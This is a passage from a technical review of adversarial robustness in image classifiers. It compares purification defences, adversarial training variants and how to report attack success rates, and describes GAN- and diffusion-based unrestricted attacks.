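where $d$ measures the difference between the distribution of reconstructed images and that of real ones. A low-distortion method tends to leave foliage blurred, whereas a realistic one invents plausible leaves. Räber and colleagues argue that the invented detail covers up the perturbation and keeps the image similar to those the classifier learned from.

Two of the tested methods, CRDR and MRIC, have a realism setting, so one network can produce both more and less realistic images. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. The last column gives its accuracy under the most damaging of the attacks tried on each system at 4/255, which included white-box PGD and BPDA.

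| Preprocessing | Clean images | PGD made on the bare classifier | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 70.3% | 65.7% | 5.2% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.0% | 44.9% | 16.3% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.7% | 59.8% | 34.5% |
| MRIC, low realism | 52.8% | 51.0% | 26.7% |
| MRIC, high realism | 63.1% | 59.3% | 39.0% |

Realism clearly helps against an attacker who knows the defence. Better accuracy on clean images explains only part of the difference. Under the strongest attack, CRDR kept 56% of its clean accuracy with high realism and 35% with low realism.

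Realism made no such difference against the plain transferred attack. Both versions of CRDR lost less than two points, and JPEG still had the highest accuracy because it does less harm to clean images. ResNet-50 is about 80% accurate without preprocessing, and high-realism CRDR lowers that by almost 20 points on clean images. That is a large loss if the only threat is plain PGD from an undefended surrogate.

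Most of these attacks used only ten steps of PGD, which makes the defense look stronger than it is. On a sample of 5,000 images, 400 steps reduced the accuracy of high-realism CRDR from 36.1% to 19.2%. Realism still helped, since the low-realism version fell to 7.7%. At 16/255, both versions fell to about 1% or less.

Räber and colleagues argue that gradient masking does not explain the advantage. Around an attacked image, the loss was about equally uneven at both realism settings, so the gradient should be equally informative. However, the loss was roughly six times more uneven than for the bare classifier, and they accept that CRDR masks gradients to some extent. They also attacked high-realism CRDR at 8/255 with gradients from different realism settings. Gradients from its own setting left 24.3% accuracy, while those from a much less realistic setting left 21.2%. Transfer from a slightly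 different version of the defence worked better than a direct attack, which fits Hanrui Wang and colleagues' finding that purifiers share weaknesses.

Diffusion purifiers also produce realistic images, and PGD through DDIM had its three lowest success rates against them. But it fooled SSNI, also a diffusion purifier, on 91.2% of images, more often than it fooled JPEG. If realism protects against transfer between purifiers, it does so unevenly, and nobody has yet measured how realistic these purifiers' images are together with how well the purifiers resist attack.

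### How purification's defenders respond

When Nie and colleagues replaced DiffPure's random return path with a deterministic one on CIFAR-10, accuracy on clean images rose slightly, to 90.8%, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. Supporters of purification can cite this as evidence that randomness is a real obstacle to attackers. But randomness also makes the attack less reliable, so the random version's higher score may partly reflect a weaker test.

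Later work partly supports that suspicion. Lee and Kim (2023) devised a stronger attack on DiffPure and then an improved purifier, whose ImageNet accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was 42.2%, compared with 38.7% for DiffPure. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested the new purifier only with the attack that had beaten DiffPure, not with one designed for the new purifier. Räber and colleagues therefore tried to design one. BPDA with an imitation network failed completely after about 2,000 hours of GPU time, probably because the purifier's output varies too much to imitate. PGD through a shortened version of the purifier worked better, reducing average accuracy at 8/255 to 28.1% on 64 images that the system had labelled correctly.

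That experiment took two days on two high-end GPUs. Needing so much computation deters casual attackers, but it also limits how thoroughly anyone can test the defence. Defenders can need a lot of computation too. Lee and Kim's purifier takes over an hour to clean 100 images on a consumer graphics card, while CRDR takes 1.5 seconds.

A defender can also put a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier, so that an attacker has to defeat both. The evidence on whether this helps conflicts. Nie and colleagues found that DiffPure and adversarial training together did better under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 than either did alone. But when Räber and colleagues added CRDR to eleven of the best ImageNet classifiers on RobustBench, every classifier's accuracy under white-box PGD at 4/255 fell by four to six points. They suggest that compression may discard features that robust classifiers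 rely on.

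## What do published success rates against defended classifiers show?

"Adversarially trained" describes how researchers trained a classifier, not how well it resists attack. Two papers can both report success against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier when one classifier barely resists an attacker with full access and the other keeps most of its accuracy against perturbations within its training budget. The papers may also use different perturbation budgets and count errors differently.

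### Single-step adversarial training

Every PGD step needs another gradient, so adversarial training with PGD is several times slower than ordinary training. The first attempts on ImageNet saved time by using a single step. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3, a convolutional network, partly on examples from an attack called Step-LL:

$$x^{\mathrm{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\mathrm{LL}})\big)$$

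Here $y_{\mathrm{LL}}$ is the label to which the classifier assigns the lowest probability, and the step moves the image toward that label. Training used perturbations of up to 16/256, almost the same as the 16/255 used in later experiments. The resulting classifier, which later papers call Inc-v3adv, resisted single-step attacks. Because multi-step attacks transferred poorly at the time, Kurakin and colleagues expected the classifier to resist transferred examples too.

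Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found that it did not. They ran Step-LL directly on each classifier and transferred Step-LL examples from an undefended Inception v4. The table shows the share of images each classifier mislabelled.

| Target | No attack | Direct Step-LL | Step-LL from Inception v4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% |
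| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, single-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% |

For Inception v3, the defence cut the rise in error under direct attack by about 90%, from 47.6 points to 4.6, but cut the rise under transferred attack by only about a third, from 21.8 points to 14.3. An attacker with full access could also have used the transferred images, so the direct attack was not the strongest one available.

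The cause lies in the training objective. Single-step training minimizes the loss on the images that one gradient step produces, $L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{step}}, y)$, as a substitute for the worst-case loss within the budget. A classifier can achieve a low value in two ways:

$$L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{step}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad L(\theta, x^{\mathrm{step}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

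Training against a single-step attack can produce either a robust classifier or one for which damaging perturbations still exist but the single step misses them. In the second case, the classifier has learned gradient masking by itself. Its parameters determine both the loss and the gradient that the attack follows, so training can curve the loss sharply around each image until the gradient there no longer points reliably toward damaging perturbations.

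Measurements support this explanation. On the undefended Inception v3, Step-LL reached about 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found, compared with 7% on Inc-v3adv. The defended classifier's gradients were larger on average (0.17 against 0.10), so training had not made the loss flatter. When Tramèr and colleagues used half the budget for a random step and the other half for the gradient step, the error of Inc-v3adv rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two gradient steps gave 58.3%, so a random first step helped the attacker more than a first step along the classifier's own gradient.

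### Ensemble adversarial training

To keep the classifier from learning to weaken the adversarial examples it trains on, Tramèr and colleagues crafted some of them on other networks. Half the images in each training batch were Step-LL examples, and their source varied at random between the classifier in training and a few undefended networks with fixed parameters, whose gradients the classifier couldn't change. They called this ensemble adversarial training, although the result is a single classifier.

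"Ensemble Adversarial Training: Attacks and Defenses" reports the highest error that any of five attacks transferred from networks not used in training caused in its classifiers. In the names later papers use for these classifiers, "ens3" and "ens4" give the number of networks that supplied adversarial examples, including the one being trained.

| Classifier | No attack | Worst transferred attack | Rise in error |
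|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 51.2% | 29.2 points |
| Inc-v3adv | 22.0% | 40.8% | 18.8 points |
| Inc-v3ens3 | 23.6% | 34.0% | 10.4 points |
| Inc-v3ens4 | 24.2% | 33.4% | 9.2 points |
| Inception-ResNet v2, undefended | 19.6% | 44.4% | 24.8 points |
| IncRes-v2adv | 19.8% | 34.5% | 14.7 points |
| IncRes-v2ens | 20.2% | 27.0% | 6.8 points |

The method roughly halved the damage that remained after single-step training. Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error under future transferred attacks, provided those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training.

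That condition soon stopped holding. Single-step FGSM was the strongest transferred attack in their tests, but momentum and later methods have since made multi-step attacks transfer much better. The choice of surrogate also matters. In *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) made examples on a surrogate with multi-step adversarial training and reduced the accuracy of an ensemble-trained Inception v3 from 66.6% to 47.1%. If this was Inc-v3ens4, whose accuracy under the earlier attacks was also 66.6%, the rise in error caused by transferred attacks roughly tripled, from 9 points to 29.

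### The Inception models as test targets

IncRes-v2ens came first among 70 entries in the first round of a 2017 competition on defences, with 95.3% accuracy against other entrants' attacks. The organizers had chosen easy images, and the model was 97.9% accurate on them without an attack. Its creators then released the parameters, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on them. The second-placed team put random resizing and padding in front of IncRes-v2ens, so a transfer paper that lists both defences as separate targets is testing one set of parameters twice.

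Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens became the usual defended targets in transfer research. The 2017 momentum paper, for example, used them as its three adversarially trained classifiers. They were suitable targets because their creators had designed them to resist transferred examples and acknowledged that they did not withstand multi-step white-box attacks.

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks, with budgets of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps, and reported accuracy under whichever attack worked best. The table shows their results beside those that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports for four current classifiers under AutoAttack.

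| ImageNet classifier | Test | Accuracy under white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | Targeted, up to 16/255 | 0.7% |
| Inception v3, single-step adversarial training | Targeted, up to 16/255 | 1.5% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training | Targeted, up to 16/255 | 1.3% |
| ResNet-101, PGD training at 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 42.2% |
| ViT-B, PGD training at 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 49.7% |
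| ConvNeXt-L, PGD training at 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 60.1% |
| Swin-L, PGD training at 4/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 62.3% |

The two halves of the table use different budgets, so the gap of roughly 40 to 60 points exaggerates the difference. PGD-trained classifiers also lose most of their accuracy under white-box attack at 16/255. When Kannan and colleagues trained an Inception v3 with PGD, its accuracy fell to 3.9% in the same test. On the other hand, a ten-step targeted attack is a much weaker test than AutoAttack. It is safe to conclude that ensemble adversarial training gives almost no white-box protection at the budget it was designed for, while current methods give considerable protection at theirs.

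Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, tested an ensemble-trained Inception v3 and seven other ImageNet classifiers. A PGD-trained classifier was the most robust under white-box attack.

The gap has widened since then, at least on CIFAR-10. On RobustBench's list for perturbation budgets of 8/255, the PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues has 44.04% accuracy under attack. The leader has 73.71% under attack and 93.68% on clean images. Bunzel (2026) found in *VanillaBench* that all 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers on the list dated from 2024 or earlier. On ImageNet, *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports that a very large vision transformer, adversarially trained on web-scale data, beat the previous AutoAttack record by 11.4 points.

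The AutoAttack column on RobustBench's leaderboard can overstate a defense's robustness. MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, has the highest AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%. But an attack that uses BPDA to get around this suppression lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks it second. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and so names MeanSparse the most robust.

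### How many errors does the attack add?

In the TransferAttack benchmark, Xiaosen Wang and colleagues list success rates of 39.7% for I-FGSM, the weakest iterative attack, and 49.7% for GRA against an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier. The benchmark doesn't give error rates for clean images, so readers have to estimate how much of each success rate is due to the attack.

The clean error could be estimated at 28.3%, the average for the defended ImageNet classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues tested, though that average comes from other classifiers and other images. The clean error might also be as high as about 39%, just below the success rate of the weakest attack.

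| Assumed error without attack | I-FGSM adds | GRA adds | Share of correct answers lost to GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.3% | 11.4 points | 21.4 points | 30% |
| 39% | 0.7 points | 10.7 points | 18% |

The second row is probably closer. FGSM, I-FGSM and two momentum attacks all had success rates between 39.7% and 40.8% against this classifier, but between 36.5% and 66.5% against VGG-16, an undefended network. If these perturbations were causing many of the defended classifier's errors, the stronger ones should have caused noticeably more. The classifier probably mislabels nearly 40% of the images without any attack, and GRA adds about ten percentage points.

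I-FGSM has a slightly higher raw success rate against the defended classifier (39.7%) than against VGG-16 (36.5%). The attack may still have had almost no effect on the defended classifier, so these rates are not proof that adversarial training doesn't help.

The choice of test images also affects what a raw success rate means. A clean error near 40% would be high even for a defended classifier, and the ensemble-trained IncRes-v2ens mislabelled only 2.1% of the competition's easy images. A raw success rate of 40% against that classifier on those images would mean that the attack caused nearly all the errors. Two papers can therefore report the same 40% for very different attacks.

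### Testing beyond the training budget

RobustBench evaluates its ImageNet classifiers against perturbations of up to 4/255, while most transfer papers attack at 16/255. PGD training at 4/255 doesn't train a classifier to resist larger perturbations. Suppose the true label's score leads the next-highest score by 2, and the worst perturbation within 4/255 cuts that lead by 1, so the classifier still predicts the true label. If the lead keeps shrinking at the same rate, a perturbation of 16/255 can cut it by 4 and change the prediction. The lead may also shrink faster beyond 4/255, because training included no perturbations that large.

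Dong, Fu and colleagues list 16/255 as the intended budget of ensemble adversarial training, so the early transfer papers that attacked the older Inception models at 16/255 tested a weak defence within its stated limits. Later researchers switched to classifiers with PGD training at 4/255 but kept attacking at 16/255, so they tested a much stronger defence at four times its limit. Similar success rates in the two groups of papers therefore do not mean that the defences are similarly good or that attacks have not improved.

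Testing at 16/255 is reasonable because real attackers don't have to stay within the defender's training budget, and it is useful to know how quickly a defence fails beyond it. But the result then measures how the defence extends to larger perturbations, and has to be reported as such. People must also still be able to recognise the true label, which becomes less certain as the budget grows.

Comparing defences at a single budget can also mislead. On CIFAR-10, Dong, Fu and colleagues found that TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had higher white-box accuracy than standard PGD training at a budget of 0.05 of the brightness range (about 13/255) but lower accuracy at 0.15 (about 38/255). They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. The curve would also show whether a 16/255 result reflects a gradual decline or a sharp drop just past the training limit.

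### Judging a defence only by transferred examples

Raw counts and oversized budgets can make a defence look worse than it is, but testing it only on examples from undefended classifiers can make it look much better. DeepSec, a platform that Xiang Ling and colleagues published in 2019 to compare attacks and defences, made its adversarial examples on an undefended classifier, replayed them on the defended ones and presented the results as a white-box evaluation.

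*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models* (Carlini, 2019) argues that such results provide very little evidence about security. It compares the method to testing one encryption system with an attack designed for another, where failure shows only that the attack does not carry over. DeepSec's conclusion that all the defences were more or less effective was false, since earlier work had already reduced the accuracy of most of them to zero.

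Carlini also objects that DeepSec rated defences by their mean accuracy over many attacks, when a real attacker would choose the attack that works best. By this average, a weak form of adversarial training came out ahead of PGD training, which contradicts earlier white-box results. DeepSec's faulty PGD training may have contributed, because it used a smaller network and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. The 2017 competition had the same weakness. The winning defence averaged 95.3% accuracy, but some attacks cut it to 11.8%, while another entry that built on IncRes-v2ens never fell below 53.6%.

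DeepSec's success rates were also misleading because it tested defended classifiers only on examples that had fooled the undefended one. Against PGD training, the single-step attack LLC looked much stronger than its multi-step version, ILLC, with a success rate of 39% compared with 16.3%. But LLC had fooled the undefended classifier on only 134 of 1,000 images, while ILLC had fooled it on all 1,000, so LLC had about 52 successes against the defended classifier and ILLC had 163. LLC could still be the stronger attack if many of its 866 omitted examples would have fooled the defended classifier despite failing against the undefended one, but that is unlikely.

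DeepSec tested perturbation budgets of up to 0.6 of the brightness range, enough to turn any image grey and then into a faint version of another image. On handwritten digits, one attack did worse at 0.6 than at 0.2. A sound attack should do at least as well with the larger budget, because it includes every perturbation that the smaller one allows.

Carlini accepts that the data may still be informative about transfer, and it is fair to limit them to that use. His criticism also applies to any later paper that tests a new defence on examples from undefended surrogates and then calls it robust.

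Using a different surrogate can lead to the opposite mistake. Dong, Fu and colleagues made their transferred examples for CIFAR-10 on the TRADES classifier because examples from less robust classifiers seldom fooled the strongest defences. The table shows accuracy under BIM, another name for I-FGSM, at 8/255. The ADP defence combines three networks trained to make different mistakes.

| CIFAR-10 target | Clean images | BIM from the TRADES classifier | White-box BIM |
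|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 92.6% | 70.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD adversarial training | 87.3% | 70.2% | 48.3% |
| ADP | 94.1% | 71.4% | 12.2% |

Judged only by the transferred examples, PGD training looks useless and ADP looks like the best choice. Fenaux and colleagues' averages suggest that examples from an undefended surrogate would have made PGD training look almost invulnerable. Neither result shows that, under white-box attack, the PGD-trained classifier kept about half its accuracy and the undefended one kept none.

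### Transfer tests as a check for gradient masking

Transfer tests are still worth running alongside white-box tests, because a transferred attack that succeeds more often than a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking. This comparison revealed the weakness of Inc-v3adv, and Tramèr and colleagues advise researchers always to run both tests.

Query attacks can also reveal that a white-box test overstated a defense's robustness. In Dong, Fu and colleagues' tests, ADP had 12.2% accuracy under white-box BIM, but 2.4% under an attack that used only the classifier's output probabilities.

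Transferred examples can fool recent defences too. One RobustBench entry from 2021 adds a component based on differential equations to an existing adversarially trained classifier. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack alone, but fell to 64.20% when examples transferred from the underlying classifier were added. RobustBench accepts such results and ranks each classifier by its best known robust accuracy, so that a defence doesn't stay high in the ranking just because AutoAttack overestimates its robustness.

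The surrogate that exposed the 2021 defence was itself adversarially trained and shared most of the target's parameters. Examples from an undefended classifier would probably have missed the problem, because they rarely fool defended targets at 8/255. Transferred examples that beat the white-box attack are strong evidence that the attack is inadequate, but masking is still possible when they do worse.

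Even tests with a strong white-box attack can overstate a defended classifier's accuracy. Kannan and colleagues trained a classifier to give similar scores to clean and attacked versions of an image, and it kept 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet in their tests. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) then reported that, for a related defence on handwritten digits, a stronger version of PGD reduced accuracy from 62.4% to 4.1%.

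### What a sound report must state

A report needs to name the training attack, its number of steps and its perturbation budget, because "adversarially trained" alone doesn't identify a target. It also needs to give the target's accuracy under a strong white-box attack at both the training and test budgets. For the older Inception models, readers would see from that accuracy that the attack had beaten a defence with little robustness.

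Researchers should describe the surrogate in the same way, including any adversarial training. They should also try defended surrogates and report the most damaging attack as well as the average.

The error rate without an attack must be measured on the same images as the error rate under attack. Ideally, a paper also reports how often the attack changes a correct answer. With 1,000 images and a success rate near 40%, the 95% margin of error from sampling alone is about three percentage points either way. Comparing attacks on the same images makes the difference between them less uncertain, but a one-point lead still means little without a significance test. Differences in implementation and random starts add more variation. When Carlini ran DeepSec's version of FGSM 16 times, its success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

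Bunzel argues that defence papers should also give the accuracy of an undefended classifier with the same architecture. He found that 30 defended ImageNet classifiers lost an average of 8.5 points of accuracy on clean images. Fenaux and colleagues' defended and undefended groups differ by only about four points, probably because the undefended group contains many smaller and older networks.

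## What makes an attack natural or manifold-bound?

The perturbation budget in PGD and the transfer attacks built on it is a poor match for human perception. Repainting a red car blue in a photograph changes many pixel values by far more than 16/255, but anyone would still call it a car. Researchers have therefore devised attacks without a pixel budget, which they call "natural", "unrestricted" or "on-manifold". They often use these words interchangeably, but the words have different meanings, and the differences affect whether a defence should stop the attack.

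### Small, unrestricted, on-manifold and natural

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines three kinds of adversarial example as sets. $O(x)$ is the label a perfect human judge would give an image $x$, $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of all images the classifier accepts as input, and $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of natural images.

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Unconstrained:}\quad & \{x \in \mathcal{I} : f(x) \ne O(x)\}\\
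\text{Constrained:}\quad & \{x+\delta \in \mathcal{I} : x \in \mathcal{N},\ \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,\ f(x+\delta) \ne O(x+\delta)\}\\
\text{Natural:}\quad & \{x \in \mathcal{N} : f(x) \ne O(x)\}
\end{aligned}$$

PGD produces constrained examples. Natural examples are ordinary test errors, meaning real photographs that the classifier gets wrong without any attacker. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes ImageNet-A, a collection of such photographs on which ImageNet classifiers had accuracies below 5%.

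Collins and colleagues attribute many of these errors to shortcuts. A classifier that associates sharks with the sea may mislabel a shark lying on sand. Different classifiers can learn the same shortcut because the same coincidences turn up in different datasets, which would explain why natural errors often transfer.

The three sets are nested. A natural example is a constrained one with $\delta = 0$, and every constrained example is also unconstrained. Readers therefore learn very little from the word "unconstrained", since an ordinary PGD image qualifies.

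Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, a framework for testing attacks on human viewers, use a narrower definition of an unrestricted example. It starts from an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and a changed version $x'$, where no pixel norm defines the change. People must still give $x'$ the same label, the classifier must give it a different one, and people must not notice the change. The last condition compares average ratings $R_H$ of how modified the images look:

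$$\big|\mathbb{E}[R_H(x')] - \mathbb{E}[R_H(x)]\big| \le \Delta$$

The tolerance $\Delta$ is 0.2. The comparison is with the original images rather than an ideal photograph, because old ImageNet pictures can already look odd. Since the condition uses averages, it is a better test of an attack's output as a whole than of any single picture.

| Image | Collins and colleagues | Fazlija and colleagues |
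|---|---|---|
| Photograph with a PGD perturbation | Constrained, so also unconstrained | Not unrestricted: a pixel norm defines the change |
| Photograph recoloured without anyone noticing | Unconstrained | Unrestricted |
| Photograph recoloured garishly, object still clear | Unconstrained | Not unrestricted: people notice |
| New image from a generator | Unconstrained | Outside the definition: there is no original |
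| Untouched photograph that the classifier gets wrong | All three | Not unrestricted: nothing changed |

By the narrower definition, the images that Collins and colleagues generate from scratch are not unrestricted adversarial examples at all.

The more useful definition depends on the attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) considers an attacker who wants to get embarrassing pictures of a person past a social network's filter. The person must stay recognisable, but the attacker doesn't care if viewers notice some editing, and can freely alter the background.

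Neither formal definition mentions the data manifold. An on-manifold example is a misclassified image that a model of real data could produce. Collins and colleagues say in their introduction that unconstrained examples must lie close to the manifold, but their formal set omits this requirement, so the garish recolouring counts as unconstrained even though it is probably far from the manifold.

### An example with two numbers

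Suppose an image consists of only two numbers, $t$ and $h$. All real images have $h = 0$, so the data manifold is a line, and the true label is the sign of $t$. A classifier has learned the rule

$$f(t,h) = \mathrm{sign}(t - 0.2 + 10h).$$

It has two faults. Its boundary on the line is at 0.2 instead of 0, and its output depends strongly on $h$, which never varied in the training data.

The point (1, 0) has a score of 0.8, so the classifier correctly labels it positive. If the attacker moves $h$ to −0.081, the score falls to −0.01 and the label flips. The true label is still positive because $t$ hasn't changed. Projecting the point back onto the line resets $h$ to 0 and undoes the attack.

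The classifier gives the point (0.1, 0) a score of −0.1 and so wrongly labels it negative. The point is already on the line, so projection can't correct the error. An on-manifold attacker who starts at (0.3, 0), which the classifier labels correctly, can move along the line to (0.1, 0). From (1, 0), though, the attacker would have to move about 0.8 along the line to reach an error, ten times as far as by leaving the line.

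Fixing one fault leaves the other. Moving the boundary to 0 makes the classifier get (0.1, 0) right, but changing $h$ to −0.11 still flips its classification of (1, 0). Removing the weight on $h$ makes the classifier ignore changes in $h$, but it still gets (0.1, 0) wrong.

### Are on-manifold examples just ordinary errors?

David Stutz and colleagues argued in 2019 that this holds for real classifiers too. Ordinary adversarial examples leave the manifold, whereas on-manifold ones are generalisation errors, the same kind of mistake a classifier makes on new data. In the two-number example, if real images are spread evenly between $t = -1$ and $t = 1$, the classifier mislabels the 10% of them with $t$ between 0 and 0.2, which are the points an on-manifold attacker looks for.

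To test the claim, they built a manifold they knew exactly by drawing letters in many typefaces and shifting, rotating, shearing and resizing them. An on-manifold attack could change only these settings, while a regular attack changed the pixels. They then trained classifiers on increasing amounts of data. As the error on new images fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, while regular attacks remained about as successful. Similar experiments on handwritten characters, pictures of clothing and faces supported the claim, but with the manifold approximated by generative models.

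The claim is partly true by definition, since any misclassified image that real data could include is an error the classifier could make in ordinary use. The experiment also shows that the two rates fall together in practice, though they need not reach zero together. An attacker searches for errors deliberately and may find images that are possible but so rare that no test set would include one. A classifier with very low test error can therefore still have on-manifold adversarial examples.

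### Searching a generator's latent space

Nobody has an exact description of the manifold of photographs, so attackers use a generator instead. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator to turn a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image that a second network can't tell from a real one. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used a type of GAN whose generator $g(z, y)$ also takes a label. Their attack works like this:

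1. Choose a true label $y$, say the digit 3, and a wrong label $y_a$.
2. Draw a random code $z^0$ and generate an image of a 3 from it.
3. Compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the code, and adjust the code instead of the pixels.
4. Repeat until the classifier gives the wrong label, then ask people whether they still see a 3.

The loss to minimize has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\log f\big(y_a \mid g(z,y)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\,0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big)$$

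Here $f(y_a \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the attacked classifier assigns to the wrong label. The middle term keeps the code near its random starting point, since otherwise the search might return the same image every time. In the last term, $c$ is an extra classifier that comes with the GAN. It must still classify the image as a 3, which serves as a rough substitute for a human judge.

The method assumes a generator that produces exactly the images that people would accept, always with the requested label. No real generator achieves this, so people have to check the results. Song and colleagues also describe a version that adds a little trainable pixel noise to the generated image, which moves the attack off the generator's manifold. They point out that if the "generator" just returned stored test images, this version would be similar to PGD. Using a generator therefore doesn't guarantee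 that an example is on-manifold.

Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, argue that GANs are poorly suited to this task. The generator is trained only on codes drawn from a normal distribution, but the attack pushes the code in directions that such draws may rarely take. The resulting image is often distorted, or really does show the object named by the wrong label. In the second case the classifier is right, but the image still counts toward the attack success rate.

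### Changing colours

Natural Color Fool starts from a photograph and changes only its colours. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Color Fool*, built a library of colour schemes from real scenes, with 20 for each of 150 kinds of object or surface. The attack divides the photograph into regions such as "car" or "mountain", picks a scheme at random for each and mixes the schemes in proportion to the regions' areas. It then moves the photograph's colours toward this mixture:

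$$x' = T(x - \mu_x) + \mu_H, \qquad T\,\Sigma_x T^\top = \Sigma_H$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\Sigma_x$ are the mean colour of the photograph and the covariance of its three colour channels, and $\mu_H$ and $\Sigma_H$ are the corresponding mean and covariance for the mixture. The formula applies the same 3-by-3 matrix $T$ to every pixel's colour.

The attack tries 50 random mixtures and keeps the one that raises the surrogate's loss most. It then adjusts $T$ with 15 momentum steps, moving no entry by more than 0.2. It repeats the whole process ten times and returns the best image.

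In these gradient steps, the attacker adjusts only nine numbers, whereas PGD adjusts about 150,000. This limits how much the attack can exploit quirks of the surrogate, but it also limits how strong the attack can be. The resulting images may still be off-manifold, because one matrix recolours the whole photograph. Although the colours come from real scenes, a colour that suits the sky may end up on the car.

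### Perturbing the latent of a diffusion model

DiffAttack and the Adversarial Content Attack (ACA) also start from a photograph, but they can change its content as well as its colours. Both use Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text descriptions. An encoder compresses the photograph into a smaller array called the latent, the diffusion process runs on this latent, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels.

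The attacks depend on DDIM, the same fast sampler that Hanrui Wang and colleagues used to attack purifiers. At each step, a network predicts the noise $n(z_t)$ in the current latent $z_t$. Subtracting it gives an estimate of the clean latent, and the sampler puts a smaller amount of the same noise back:

$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;n(z_t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad z_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\;\hat z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\;n(z_t)$$

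As with DiffPure, $a_t$ falls from 1 toward 0 as noise increases. DDIM adds no fresh noise, so an attacker can run the steps backwards, a process called DDIM inversion, to find a noisy latent that denoises almost exactly to a given photograph.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack. It inverts the photograph part of the way, changes the latent and denoises it again. Full inversion would let the attack disturb the layout, which the early denoising steps settle, so it changes only what the later steps fill in. Three losses guide the change:

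- The attack loss makes the surrogate mislabel the finished image.
- The transfer loss uses the diffusion model as a second surrogate. Stable Diffusion has attention maps that show which parts of an image it links to each word of the caption. The attack spreads the attention for the object's name evenly over the image, so that the model no longer locates the object.
- The structure loss keeps a different set of attention maps, which record how parts of the image resemble one another, close to those of the original.

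They also tried changing the text input and leaving the latent alone, but the resulting images transferred poorly.

In *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) present ACA. They assume that a generative model can map natural images onto a low-dimensional manifold, and that moving along it keeps an image realistic. ACA inverts the photograph to a latent and runs the momentum attack MI-FGSM on the latent values instead of the pixels, as Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment*. A projection keeps the latent within a fixed distance of the original. As with DiffPure, computing a gradient through every denoising step would take too much memory, so ACA takes the gradient at the end of the process and multiplies it by a constant.

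The latent budget has a different effect from a pixel budget, since a small change in a latent can cause a large change in the image. Jiang and colleagues warn that even slight perturbations can shift an image's meaning, and Chen (2023) makes a similar objection to latent attacks in general in *AdvDiffuser*. Still, the approach has spread, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists versions that attack face recognition by altering make-up or repainting parts of the face.

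### Guiding the generation of a new image

Guided generation needs no photograph. A diffusion model normally turns noise into an image of a requested class. Dai and colleagues add a nudge from the classifier under attack after each denoising step:

$$x_{t-1}^{*} = x_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_a \mid x_{t-1})$$

At each step, the model moves the image toward the true class, while the classifier's gradient nudges it to make the wrong label $y_a$ more probable. The scale $s$ sets the strength of the nudge, and $\sigma_t$ is the size of the noise at that step. If the attack fails, AdvDiff uses the gradient at the finished image to adjust the starting noise, then generates the image again. Many small nudges should degrade the image less than one large change to a GAN's latent code.

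Collins and colleagues designed NatADiff to imitate natural errors. They start from the observation that misclassified photographs often contain features of the wrong class, so they ask the diffusion model to include some. Let $n$ be the model's noise prediction without any prompt, $n_y$ its prediction for the true class, and $n_{\text{both}}$ its prediction for a prompt that names both classes, such as "banana and burger". The direction of each step is

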